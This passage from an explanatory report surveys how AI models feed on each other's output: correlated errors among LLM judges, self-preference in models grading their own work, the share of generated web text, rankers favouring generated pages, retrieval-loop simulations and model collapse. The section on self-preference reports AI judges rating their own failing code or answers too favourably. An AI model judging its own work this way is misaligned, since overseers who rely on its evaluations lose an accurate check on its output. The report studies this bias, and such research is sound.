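Any two of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. Their error rate was 8%, so when one was wrong, the other was also wrong about 60% of the time. Mixing strong and weak models made the errors much less correlated, but the three strongest judges still had the most accurate majority vote. On a separate set of safety questions, where the leading models were less accurate, the mixed group did best.

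Mistakes in the reference labels could partly explain this pattern. If 4% of the labels were wrong, three judges that each disagreed with 8% of the labels would have an error correlation of nearly 0.5 even if their real mistakes were independent. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly changing up to 10% of the labels hardly affected the correlation among small models. But the leading models disagree with so few labels that a handful of wrong ones could affect their correlation much more.

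The trend also has exceptions. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the deviations of the two best models, Claude and Gemini, had a correlation of only 0.12 across 62 tasks, whereas those of the weaker models correlated at 0.90. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models' errors in numerical estimates correlated at 0.64 to 0.83, depending on the measure. Weak models can therefore share errors too, and the effect of capability seems to depend on the task.

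The size of the correlation also depends on what counts as an error. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for people. But forecasters who all give an event a 50% chance will have identical errors, so a high correlation may partly reflect events that nobody could have predicted.

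### Whether models favour their own answers

A model that checks its own output has all the blind spots it had when writing it, and may also favour that output for other reasons. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) uses "self-preference" to mean a model's tendency to favour its own text over text by people or other models, without assuming that the model has any notion of itself.

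Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether models favour their own answers even when verdicts can be checked objectively. They had 12 models judge whether code would pass tests, then compared the verdicts with the real results. When code had failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to judge wrongly that it had passed if GPT-5 had written the code as if an unrelated model had. GPT-5 was an extreme case, as the ratio was below 2.3 for ten of the 12 models, and its wrong verdicts were rare, since it judged 97% of all tests correctly. On medical conversations, where the criteria were more subjective, self-preference changed models' scores by up to 10 points out of 100. In a separate test of instruction-following, using a panel of five models as judges reduced the bias but did not remove it.

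A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) finds that this explains much of the self-preference in capable models, but that stronger models show more harmful bias in the rarer cases where their own answers are wrong.

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) raise the more serious objection that a model unable to answer a question is probably also bad at judging answers to it, whoever wrote them. To separate this effect from self-preference, they replaced the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured how often the judge still chose it. Across 37,448 comparisons, this control accounted for about 90% of the apparent self-preference. On one set of general-knowledge questions, Llama 3.1 8B favoured its own wrong answers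 35.5% of the time, only 0.3 percentage points more often than it favoured other models' wrong answers. For the larger Llama 3.3 70B, a gap of 23 points remained.

Later studies disagree about whether hiding which model wrote an answer reduces bias. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had models judge selections instead of written text, which removed differences in style. Self-preference disappeared when the source of each selection was hidden. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, even when the label was false. But in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, even when names were hidden. Revealing the names slightly reduced the bias. Judges may favour their own written answers because the wording is familiar or because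 they agree with the medical claims.

Each explanation suggests a different remedy for a pipeline. Removing names may help if labels influence the judge, and using a different model as the judge may help if the judge favours its own style. If the question is too hard for the judge, the pipeline needs to give it the source or use a more capable judge.

### When everyone uses the same model

Separate organisations may also rely on the same model. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that this can make decisions worse overall, even if the shared system is more accurate than any alternative and nothing unexpected happens.

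In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same candidates, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second has to take the algorithm's second choice. If the second firm uses its own evaluator instead, it can hire that evaluator's first choice unless the first firm has already hired that candidate.

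When a firm's rival uses the algorithm, using it too gives the firm an advantage if it hires first but loses the benefit of a second opinion if it hires second. If the algorithm is just accurate enough for these effects to balance, the firm has no reason to prefer either method. But using the algorithm also hurts the rival, because the firm becomes more likely to take the best candidate when it hires first. If the algorithm is slightly more accurate than this, each firm does better by using it whatever the other does, yet both would do better if neither used it.

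The result assumes that human evaluators are equally accurate and make independent errors, whereas real recruiters may share prejudices. It also assumes that when two rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first choice on either is on average better than the second, and that a firm does better when its rival chooses less accurately. The theorem shows that some level of accuracy causes harm, but a sufficiently accurate algorithm would still leave both firms better off. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the possible loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

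Kim and colleagues tested some of these ideas by simulating a job market with real CVs and 20 language models. Firms were worst at hiring the strongest candidates when they all used the same randomly chosen model. They did best when each used one of the latest models. Those models' errors were more alike than those of a random selection of models, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

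If 20 firms each interviewed a random quarter of applicants, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to pick whom to interview, about 20% got none, although some of them may have been poor candidates for every job. When all firms used the same model, applicants who got offers tended to end up at firms they liked better, because they had more offers to choose from.

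Kleinberg and Raghavan's argument also depends on firms competing for something only one of them can have, whereas several users can share a correct label. If two safety inspectors use the same classifier to find Tarnbeck's leak reports, both benefit when it is more accurate, but neither will follow up a report it misses.

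## How much web text is generated, and whether it is less accurate

The designer of a pipeline decides which model's output another model will read, but nobody decides this for the open web. The size of the retrieval and training loops therefore depends partly on how much generated text search engines and developers can collect there.

### A quarter of crawled pages

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) give the most thorough estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of the public web that many developers use for training data, in 71 snapshots taken between January 2019 and August 2026. They estimate that 23.6% of pages in the last snapshot contained text that a language model had written or edited, compared with almost none before 2022. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and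 early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

The increase was uneven. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by PageRank, a score that depends on how many other sites link to a site and how well connected those sites are. Generated or edited text appeared on 11.6% of pages from the 900 or so best-connected sites, such as WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, and on 27.5% of pages from the least connected sites, which mostly belong to small businesses, local organisations and individuals. The share was 32.8% for pages only in English and 17.0% for pages with no English. It was about 30% on .com sites and 6% on .gov and .edu sites.

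False confirmation is most dangerous for obscure facts. Generated text is most common on the kind of small site that may be the only source for such a fact, and least common on the institutional sites a careful reader would use to check it.

The 23.6% counts a page whose grammar a chatbot fixed the same as a page a chatbot wrote in full, so it doesn't measure the share of pages on which a model supplied the facts. Laban and colleagues found that editing can introduce errors too, but a model has far more opportunity to hallucinate when it writes a page from scratch. The estimate also leaves out pages with fewer than 500 characters of text, pages behind logins and most social media.

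### Correcting for the detectors' mistakes

Programs that detect generated text make the same two kinds of mistake as the classifier that sorted Tarnbeck's customer messages. They flag some human text and miss some generated text. Rearranging the earlier formula gives

true share = (share flagged − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

If a detector flags 25% of pages, wrongly flags 4.5% of human-written ones and catches 72% of generated ones, about 30% of the pages are actually generated. Visokay and colleagues used the same idea in a more elaborate statistical model, with separate error rates for different languages and kinds of page.

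They measured false positives by running their detectors on the 30 snapshots from before 2022, when the web held so little generated text that nearly every flag must have been a mistake. Open Pangram, their main detector, flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages and 28.5% of the pages that mixed English with another language, perhaps because it was reacting to site templates. They also ran a stronger commercial detector on 20,100 of these old pages, and it flagged only two.

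The researchers couldn't measure misses in the same way, because nobody knows which recent pages are generated, so they used collections of text of known origin. Excluding texts that overlapped with Open Pangram's training data lowered its apparent sensitivity to fully generated English text from 90% to about 73%. In other languages it caught only 36%, and that figure comes from text by 2023 models, so the estimate for non-English pages is much less certain.

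The larger uncertainty is whether the detector's error rates have changed since 2021. If it flags more pages each year, the web may contain more generated text, or the detector may be making more false positives, perhaps because people now write more like chatbots. The main model allows the error rates to change once, and most variations on it gave estimates between 22% and 24%. Allowing no change gave 27.7% but fitted the data much worse. In a smaller trial, letting the false-positive rate keep changing gave estimates from 9% to 22%. The published margin of 22.9% to 24.4% therefore understates the total uncertainty.

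The second detector, Binoculars, which scores text by how predictable it is, adds little support for Open Pangram's results. In the latest snapshots, it flagged only 8% to 13% of the pages that Open Pangram flagged, although it had detected 34% to 73% of the generated or edited text in the test collections. Either generated web pages are harder for Binoculars to detect than the test texts were, or a fair number of Open Pangram's flags are wrong.

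### Why the estimates run from 10% to 50%

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), at the US-based Pew Research Center, reached a much lower figure in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* They took 10,000 English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots and found that 10% of those from July 2026 showed significant signs of AI-generated or AI-edited text. Visokay and colleagues also used Open Pangram, but their estimate for English-only pages a month later was more than three times as high.

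Part of the gap comes from differences in the text tested. Visokay and colleagues first removed menus and other standard page elements, then dropped pages with little text left. They calculate that without those steps, their detector would flag 13% to 19% of English pages. They describe this range as bracketing Pew's 10%, but all of it is higher. The detector's settings probably explain some of the rest. According to the Pew Research Center methodology, Pew's version flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, compared with 4.5% for Visokay and colleagues. A setting that raises so few false alarms probably misses more generated text, and Pew did not correct for misses.

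The generated share also depends on whether a study counts all pages or only new ones, because much of the web predates ChatGPT's release in November 2022. When Bestvater and colleagues looked only at pages dated after the release, the share rose from 10% to 35%. Only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, and those may not be typical.

Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, also arrived at about 35%, for websites newly published by mid-2025. They sampled pages that the Internet Archive had captured for the first time, at most one per site, and tested the longest paragraph of English text on each. The match with Pew is partly a coincidence, because Pew's figure is from a year later and covers everything dated since ChatGPT's release. Dolezal and colleagues also used a different detector and did not correct for its errors.

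The highest estimate covers only articles. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (2026) examined 55,400 English articles from Common Crawl with three detectors and classed 49.9% of those published in early 2026 as mostly generated. Each detector wrongly flagged less than 2% of articles from before ChatGPT. On average, each also missed less than 2% of test articles taken straight from a model, but Graphite did not test generated articles that a person had rewritten.

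| Source | What it counted | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages | July 2026 | 10% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in any language with at least 500 characters | August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | The same, English only | August 2026 | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | English pages from new sites | Mid-2025 | 35% |
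| Graphite | New English articles, mostly generated | Early 2026 | 50% |

In 2022, Europol, the EU's police agency, forecast that 90% of online content would be AI-generated by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). None of the figures above is close to that.

The studies also seem to disagree about the trend. Graphite found that the generated share of new articles had stayed near 50% since early 2025, while Visokay and colleagues found that growth across all pages sped up over the same period. A steady share of new pages cannot explain faster growth, because it raises the share of all pages by less each year. For example, if an archive of 1,000 human-written pages gains 200 pages a year, half of them generated, the generated share will be 8% after one year, 14% after two and 19% after three. Generated text may be spreading on pages that Graphite doesn't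 count, such as company home pages, or site owners may be using models to rewrite old pages. Some of the acceleration could also be a rise in false positives.

### Whether the web is becoming less accurate

Dolezal and colleagues also tested whether the web had become less accurate as generated text spread, which most of the US adults they surveyed believed. They had GPT-4o mini extract up to five checkable claims from each page in a sample. Fifty people each searched for evidence on the claims from five pages and marked every claim as supported, refuted, disputed between sources or lacking enough evidence. The researchers then compared the share of refuted claims in each month with the amount of generated text. The correlation was −0.19, so months with more generated text tended to have a slightly smaller share of refuted claims, but a correlation that weak could easily be due to chance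 (p = 0.27).

The test was too small to detect anything but a large fall in accuracy. About a fifth of the checking work was duplicated, so the 50 people covered roughly 200 pages, or about six pages and at most 30 claims for each of the 33 months. Dolezal and colleagues don't give the error rates, but if 5% of claims were false in 2022, chance alone would typically move the monthly figure by about four percentage points. Even if the true rate had then risen steadily to 12% by mid-2025, the test would have had only about an even chance of a statistically significant result.

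If generated pages made up 35% of the total and the error rate on human pages stayed at 5%, a rise of that size would require a quarter of the claims on generated pages to be false. If generated pages were twice as error-prone as human ones, the overall rate would rise from 5% to less than 7%, and the test would almost certainly have missed it. Comparing generated pages directly with human ones would be more sensitive, but Dolezal and colleagues report that comparison only for meaning and tone.

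The test also counted a claim as false only if a checker found evidence against it. A checker who couldn't find Tarnbeck's annual report would have marked the false $54.0 million for material costs as "not enough evidence", and it would not have counted as an error. The method probably misses hallucinated details about obscure subjects most often. The result is therefore good evidence against a flood of easily refuted falsehoods, but weak evidence that generated pages are as accurate as human ones.

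The evidence for a loss of variety is somewhat stronger. Generated and edited pages were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than human-written pages, and scored about twice as high for positive tone. Months with more generated text also had more uniform and more positive pages overall. A similar test of writing style found no significant change.

Both differences could reflect who uses models, though. If companies generate mainly marketing pages, those pages would be alike and cheerful even if people had written them. The monthly correlations are also hard to interpret, because anything else that increased between 2022 and 2025 would also correlate with generated text. The similarity scores were low for both groups, at 0.070 and 0.053 on a scale where identical texts score 1, as expected for pages on unrelated subjects.

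### What ChatGPT cites

A generated page enters the retrieval loop only if a search step returns it. Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* found that 14% of the articles that ranked in Google and 18% of those that chatbots cited were generated. More recent figures are much higher. For *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) collected the pages that ChatGPT cited in answer to about 1,000 questions, to use as starting material for simulations of the retrieval loop. The detector GPTZero classed 38.9% of them as generated in January 2026 and 42.7% in June.

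These questions were not typical of what people ask. About five in six asked for a comparison of products, businesses or places, such as the best restaurants in San Francisco. Druck and Smith note that marketers target such questions. The generated share for these was 41.1% in January and 45.8% in June. For more general questions, such as how to improve one's personal branding, it was 20.6% in January and 27.5% in June. If half the cited pages had come from each group, the January total would have been about 31%. Druck and Smith also left out questions that ChatGPT answered without searching, and counted pages that GPTZero labelled as a mixture of human and generated text.

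False positives probably don't explain much of the result, since GPTZero wrongly flagged only 1.4% of older articles in Graphite's test. But Graphite, where Smith is chief executive and Druck is chief AI officer, has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells companies advice on how to appear in search results and chatbot answers. Its publications also conflict. In May 2026, four months after Druck and Smith had collected the first set of citations, Graphite was still telling readers that generated articles largely don't appear in Google or ChatGPT. The choice of questions may explain some of the difference, but an independent count on ordinary questions would be more reliable than either figure.

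The figures also don't show that ChatGPT's search is biased toward generated pages. The 42.7% is well above the generated share of all web pages but below Graphite's 50% for new articles, and searches for the best products tend to find recent articles. Detecting a bias would require comparing the pages that a search step returns with the other pages it could have returned for the same question.

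## What happens when search returns generated pages

A generated page affects later answers only if a search step finds it and a model uses it. Some search systems rank generated text above equally relevant human-written text, which makes this more likely. In simulations of the retrieval loop, answers grew more alike and human-written pages largely disappeared from the results, but the share of correct answers hardly changed.

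### From one page to the next

A chatbot can repeat the false Tarnbeck figure only after a search engine adds the published report to its index, the stored copy of the web that it searches. The search step then has to rank the report among the top few pages, which are all the model receives. The model's answer can feed back into later searches only if somebody publishes it.

The loop probably breaks most often at the publication step, since most people read a chatbot's answer and never publish it. If people ask 200 questions a year about Tarnbeck's costs and one answer in a hundred ends up on a website, the loop adds two pages a year. Copies of an error about such an obscure subject should therefore build up slowly, unless somebody publishes generated pages in bulk without waiting for questions. The simulations add new generated text in every round, so ten rounds could correspond to months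 or many years.

### Why generated text can rank higher

Keyword rankers score a page by the words it shares with the question and give rare words more weight. Neural rankers turn the question and the page into two long lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then score how well the lists match. Many neural rankers start out as small language models and learn to rank from examples.

In *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested whether text ranks differently when a language model writes it. They had Llama 2 rewrite about 5,000 scientific abstracts and 110,000 Wikipedia passages without changing the meaning. People who compared 100 pairs judged the two versions equally relevant in 99 cases. The researchers then used rankers to search the originals and rewrites together. The table shows how often the top result was a relevant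 original abstract and how often it was a relevant rewritten one.

| Ranker | Human original | Llama 2 rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 (keywords) | 26.7% | 21.0% |
| Contriever (neural) | 24.0% | 31.0% |
| TAS-B (neural) | 20.0% | 31.7% |
| ANCE (neural) | 15.3% | 24.7% |
| monoT5 (neural, reorders BM25's top 100) | 19.7% | 39.7% |

Dai and colleagues used the term source bias for neural rankers' tendency to rank model-written copies above the human originals. Keyword ranking tended to place the originals higher, but this difference mostly disappeared when ChatGPT did the rewriting. The test was very sensitive because each original competed with a copy of equal relevance, so even a tiny difference in score decided which came first. Pages on the open web differ much more in relevance, so the same bias would change their order less often.

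One proposed cause is that generated text is more predictable. Language models tend to choose likely words, so their text is easy for another language model to predict, and a ranker built on such a model may score it as more relevant than it is. In *Perplexity Trap*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) had Llama 2 rewrite passages at several temperatures. Lower temperatures produced more predictable text, and the ANCE ranker gave that text higher relevance scores on all three datasets.

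They also estimated the effect of predictability for six rankers on three datasets. More predictable text scored higher in 16 of the 18 combinations, and the effect was statistically significant in ten. But their method in effect divides the score gap between generated and human texts by the gap in predictability. If rankers also score generated text higher for another reason, such as a more direct style, the method wrongly attributes that effect to predictability.

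*Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (Xion and Nejdl, 2026) instead compared individual pairs, checking how often the version that was more predictable to a ranker's own language model also got the higher relevance score. The rate was close to the 50% expected by chance, and for one ranker it was only 42%.

Their results suggest that training causes source bias. Before Contriever was trained on MS MARCO, a large collection of search questions with passages that people had marked as relevant, it ranked human abstracts first more often than rewrites (27.7% against 22.7%). After training, it ranked rewrites first more often. Its preference also depended on the training text. Contriever strongly favoured human passages after training on human-written Wikipedia text, and generated passages after training on Llama 2's version of the same text. Source bias could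 therefore grow if developers train new rankers on web pages that are increasingly generated.

*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in a larger test of 13 rankers on 14 datasets. All five rankers that had learned mainly from relevance labels favoured generated text on every dataset, though nine of those 70 results could be chance. The other eight rankers gave mixed results. This may be because the passages people marked as relevant were more predictable than the rest of the collection and used slightly rarer words. Generated text differs from human text in the same two ways, so a ranker that learns to treat these traits as signs of relevance will favour it. Predictability is at most a small part of the explanation, since its correlation with the rankers' scores was only about −0.03.

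Engineers can reduce rankers' bias toward generated text. A ranker learns by comparing relevant passages with irrelevant ones. Huang and colleagues chose the irrelevant ones from passages that people had marked as relevant to other questions, so the ranker could no longer use polished writing to identify the right passage. Generated text's share of the top five places, weighted by rank, fell from 55% to about 51%, but the ranker also became less accurate. Another method needs no retraining. It finds the average difference between the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent texts) of generated and human texts, then removes that component from every page's embedding. Across five rankers, this eliminated between a third and nine tenths of the bias.

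All these experiments used openly available rankers. Commercial search engines also use links and other signals, so their bias could be larger or smaller.

### Ten rounds of searching and answering

*Spiral of Silence* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) simulated the whole retrieval loop with 800 factual questions and an index of human-written documents. First, five models, including GPT-3.5 and a version of Llama 2, each wrote a short background document for every question without searching. In each of the next ten rounds, a search found the top five documents for each question. Every model then wrote a new document from these and what it had learned in training, and the new documents were added to the index.

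Generated documents took a large share of the top results almost at once. When the index held only five per question, they filled 20% to 58% of the top five places under keyword ranking, depending on the question set, and 81% to 86% under one of the neural rankers. By the tenth round, less than 10% of the top 50 results were human-written.

Source bias is only one possible reason. The models had written each document to answer the exact question being searched, so many of the documents may have ranked highly because they were relevant. By the last round, there were also about 50 generated documents per question, enough to fill all 50 places in the results, and Chen and colleagues had added no new human-written ones.

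Between the first and tenth rounds, the share of questions with a correct answer in the top five retrieved documents fell by about a fifth on the two question sets for which the paper gives an average. Yet the models' answers stayed about as accurate as before.

Generated pages can reduce how often search finds the right answer without lowering the model's score. Suppose search finds the right answer to 85 of 100 questions, but the model answers only 60 of those 85 correctly and gets the rest of the 100 wrong. For each of the other 25, the right answer is on a single human-written page that the model doesn't use. If generated pages push those 25 pages out of the results, search finds the right answer to only 60 questions, but the model's score doesn't change because it was already getting those 25 questions wrong.

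Chen and colleagues found that by the tenth round, the top five documents almost always contained the right answer if the model answered correctly, and almost never did if it answered wrongly. Fewer than 1% of answers switched between right and wrong in a round. So the loop made the models' existing errors very hard to correct, though it didn't make the models less accurate.

Better models didn't stop generated pages from displacing human-written ones. In a separate run with keyword ranking, the researchers used stronger models as the rounds went on. On one set of questions, accuracy rose from 29.5% to 33.7%, but the human-written share of the top five results fell from 78% to 6%. On another set, accuracy rose from 35.5% to 44.2% and the human-written share fell from 87% to 19%. The strongest of these models date from 2023 or early 2024, so current ones might answer many of the questions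 without search.

In another run, the first generated documents supported a false answer to each question. The models recovered slightly over the rounds, but on two of the four question sets they still gave the planted answer more often than the right one.

The researchers also tried two filters on the search results, but the human-written share kept falling under both. The first removed documents that a detector classed as generated. It kept more than 30% of the top five results human-written on one set of questions, but answers became less accurate on all four sets, perhaps because the detector also removed useful human-written documents. The second replaced documents that were too similar to the rest. It didn't reduce accuracy, but it saved few human-written documents.

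### A stable score with copied sources

Accuracy also held steady in the search experiment by Yu and colleagues, which used newer models, even when 67% of the available pages and about 80% of the top ten results were generated. The generated pages made up 82% to 87% of the sources the answers cited.

The generated articles had two advantages that ordinary generated pages may lack. First, Yu and colleagues told the model to write like a specialist in search rankings and gave it distinctive keywords from the original pages. This probably explains why even keyword ranking favoured the articles, unlike in the test by Dai and colleagues. Second, the articles were correct more often than the originals. A ranker that picked correct pages at random would have returned about 72% generated pages, so bias does not explain the whole rise from 67% to 80%.

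The answers didn't improve even though the results contained many more correct pages, probably because an article that merges three of the original pages can state the answer more clearly but adds no independent evidence.

The experiment can't show what happens to an error over several generations, because no generated article drew on an earlier one. In a separate condition with deliberately low-quality pages, accuracy fell by less than three percentage points.

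### When a model reads its own answers

Druck and Smith simulated what happens when models' answers become sources for later answers. They began each simulation with the pages that ChatGPT or Google had cited for a question. In every round, a model answered the question ten times, then turned one or more of the answers into online articles that could serve as sources in the next round. They tried three ways of adding these articles to the sources. The table shows what share of the simulations with GPT-5.2 Chat, a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, ended in what they call collapse.

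| Design | Change in each round | Rounds | Product, business or place comparisons | Other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace All | New articles replace every source | 10 | 88% | 91% |
| Replace One | One article replaces one original source | 20 | 88% | 95% |
| Search | One article joins a pool, and a search step picks ten passages | 30 | 77% | 75% |

A comparison question counted as collapsed when all ten answers named the same things. Other questions counted as collapsed when the answers in every pair checked were paraphrases of each other. In total, 1,216 of 1,528 simulations collapsed across all the experiments, which also included Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. About 126 of these had already met the definition in the first round, before any self-written article appeared, so the loop's own effect is slightly smaller than the total. In a control without self-written articles,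 answers continued to vary as usual.

When one self-written article replaced one of the five to ten original sources, 23% of the comparison questions collapsed, compared with 29% when such articles replaced every source.

Models cited the self-written articles more often than other pages. At that stage of the Replace One design, the citation rate was 38.9% for self-written articles, 9.4% for other generated pages and 7.4% for human pages. Quality explains only part of the gap, since among sources that GPT-5.2 gave top marks for directness, organisation and relevance, the rate was still 38.2% for self-written articles and 13.3% for the originals.

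This may be a form of self-preference, but it may also be because each article expanded an answer to the same question and so already covered what the next answer needed. Druck and Smith did not test whether a model would cite another model's article just as often if it came from the same process. Their prompts also did not name the author of each article. *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* reports that models can favour sources labelled as human-written when the prompt does name the author.

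The answers that survived were not necessarily the best. For a question about the best streamers on the video site Twitch, one name that appeared in half of the first answers later appeared in every answer, while some names that had appeared often dropped out. Nine runs of the same question ended with different lists. Even items in every first answer disappeared by the end about 7% to 10% of the time. This is partly due to chance. If half of a model's answers mention a streamer, an article made from a single answer has an even chance of leaving that streamer out.

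These results apply to a narrow set of conditions. Druck and Smith excluded purely factual questions because people usually want identical answers to those, so the simulations cannot show whether errors spread. About three quarters of the simulations used comparison questions. Two of the designs forced the model to read its own articles, and none added new human pages. Nobody knows how often a real chatbot retrieves a page based on its own earlier answer to the same question.

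### Several models sharing one store

Real search systems contain text by many models, which might preserve some variety. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLM Web Dynamics* with small models from Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral that shared a store of text. The store began with 20 human posts about cryptocurrencies, split almost evenly between positive, neutral and negative. In each of 60 rounds, every model read a random half of the store, wrote one-sentence predictions about Bitcoin and added one to the store.

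The models' predictions clearly differed at first but were nearly the same by the end. The distance between the models' average answers, measured using embeddings, fell from about 20 to about 5. Each model's own answers also became nearly identical to one another. The store had no ranker, so source bias cannot have caused the convergence.

The experiment covered only one question, on which the models grew more alike partly because they read so much of the same text. With three new posts per round, generated text made up 3t ÷ (20 + 3t) of the store after t rounds, or 90% after 60 rounds.

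Wang, Pang and colleagues also proved that this kind of convergence happens in a simplified mathematical version. Each model is a fixed set of bell curves, which can represent possible opinions, with a weight for how often the model expresses each one. In every round, the models add random points from their curves to a shared store, then adjust their weights to fit a random sample of it. As the store grows, large samples from it become more alike, and so do the weights. The proof shows only that the models end up agreeing, which could be on an opinion that few of the original human posts expressed, or on a false one.

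### Whether variety survives

Variety fell in all the experiments that fed generated text back into search, even though their designs differed a lot, so the evidence that closed loops make answers more alike is fairly strong. Random sampling can cause this loss of variety without any ranking bias, and both source bias and frequent self-citation would make it worse.

The web is not a closed loop, though, because people continue to publish. If each round adds g generated pages and h human ones, the generated share of the total approaches

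g ÷ (g + h)

instead of 100%. With equal numbers, it settles at half. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, ranking roughly doubled the odds that a top result was generated once half or more of the pages were. At that rate, two thirds of the top results would be generated and a third would still be human.

Those human pages preserve variety only if their content is independent of model output. Druck and Smith point out that a writer may ask ChatGPT for a list of the best films and then write the article without further help. A detector would correctly class the page as human-written, but the page would still repeat the model's choices. The simulations so far don't include such pages or a steady supply of new human ones, so we can't use them to predict how fast variety will fall on the real web, or where it will level off.

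### Whether answers stay true

There is less evidence on factual accuracy, and it is less alarming. Of these loop experiments, only the one by Chen and colleagues checked factual answers over many rounds, and accuracy held steady. In terms of the earlier repair model, the chances of a new error (e) and of a repair (c) both fell close to zero, so answers barely changed after the first few rounds.

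If most early pages are right, the loop helps keep the answer right. But if the first page is wrong, as with Tarnbeck's costs, each copy makes a correction less likely to appear among the top results. An answer that was right at first can also become false. If Tarnbeck restated its accounts, pages with the old figure could outnumber pages with the new one for years. Questions whose answers never change cannot reveal this problem.

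A current model might do better by opening the annual report itself, as re-grounding requires, but only if the search returns the report ahead of the pages that repeat $54.0 million.

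## What happens when models are trained on generated text

In the search experiments, the models never changed, so a better search could still have retrieved the original pages. Lost information is harder to recover in a training loop. A model trained only on text that earlier models wrote cannot learn facts missing from that text, and it may learn the text's errors. To study model collapse, researchers train a model, have it write a new dataset, train another model on that dataset, and repeat the cycle for several rounds, or generations.

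### How sampling loses rare facts

Even a model that reproduces the original proportions exactly can lose a rare fact by chance, as a random sample of documents can. If 1 in 1,000 sentences states a fact and the model writes 1,000 sentences, the chance that none of them states it is again about 37%. If the fact survives, it can be lost the same way in the next round. The table shows how likely the fact is to have disappeared when all datasets are large and the same size, and each generation learns only from the one before.

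| Copies expected in the first dataset | Gone after 1 round | Gone after 10 rounds | Gone after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 84% | 98% |
| 10 | almost 0 | 18% | 82% |
| 100 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 14% |

What protects a fact is the number of copies, so a larger dataset helps only if it contains more of them.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, show that this process eventually fills the whole dataset with a single item. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) calls this end state total collapse. The chance that a given item is the last one left equals its share of the original data. Sampling does not favour true statements, so if Tarnbeck's annual report gives the correct $48.0 million once and thirty websites give $54.0 million, the false figure has a 30 in 31 chance of displacing the true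 one. That chance would be higher still if the model were biased towards the likeliest answer.

Total collapse takes a very long time with realistic amounts of data. Schaeffer and colleagues note that the expected number of rounds before collapse grows with the size of the dataset. They calculate that with about a quadrillion tokens of public text, people could train trillions of models before noticing its onset. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, likewise find that forgetting is slow in simple models with many samples. But a fact that appears only once in the dataset can disappear in the first round, however large the dataset is.

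### A curve refitted to its own samples

Other properties of text vary by degree, and researchers often represent them with a bell curve (a Gaussian), which has a mean and a variance, or spread. Suppose someone draws 100 numbers from such a curve, fits a new curve to them, draws 100 numbers from the new curve, and continues in this way. The standard fitting method, maximum likelihood, picks the curve that makes the sample most probable. It slightly underestimates the variance because it measures spread around the sample's own mean instead of the true one. With 100 numbers, the new curve has on average 99% of the old one's variance, so the average share left after 100 rounds is

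0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

A few runs that happen to keep more of the variance raise this average, but a typical run keeps only about 13%. Correcting the underestimate slows the shrinkage but doesn't stop it, and Shumailov and colleagues' proof uses the corrected formula. The variance still shrinks because the changes multiply. A 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the original variance, so random rises and falls of equal percentage reduce the variance in the long run.

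The mean can drift as well. Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, describe repeated training as a random walk, in which each new estimate differs from the previous one by a small random amount. If the variance stays fixed at 1 and each sample has n numbers, every round adds 1/n to the expected squared error of the mean. After 100 rounds with 100 numbers each, the mean is typically off by about 1, the standard deviation of the original numbers. The same loop can reduce both variety, as the variance shrinks, and accuracy, as the mean drifts.

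### The experiments of 2023 and 2024

Shumailov and colleagues made the term "model collapse" widely known with a 2023 preprint, *The Curse of Recursion*, and the 2024 version in *Nature*. In early collapse, a model loses information about rare content. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less. The researchers attribute collapse to errors from finite samples, models that may be too simple to represent the data, and imperfect training.

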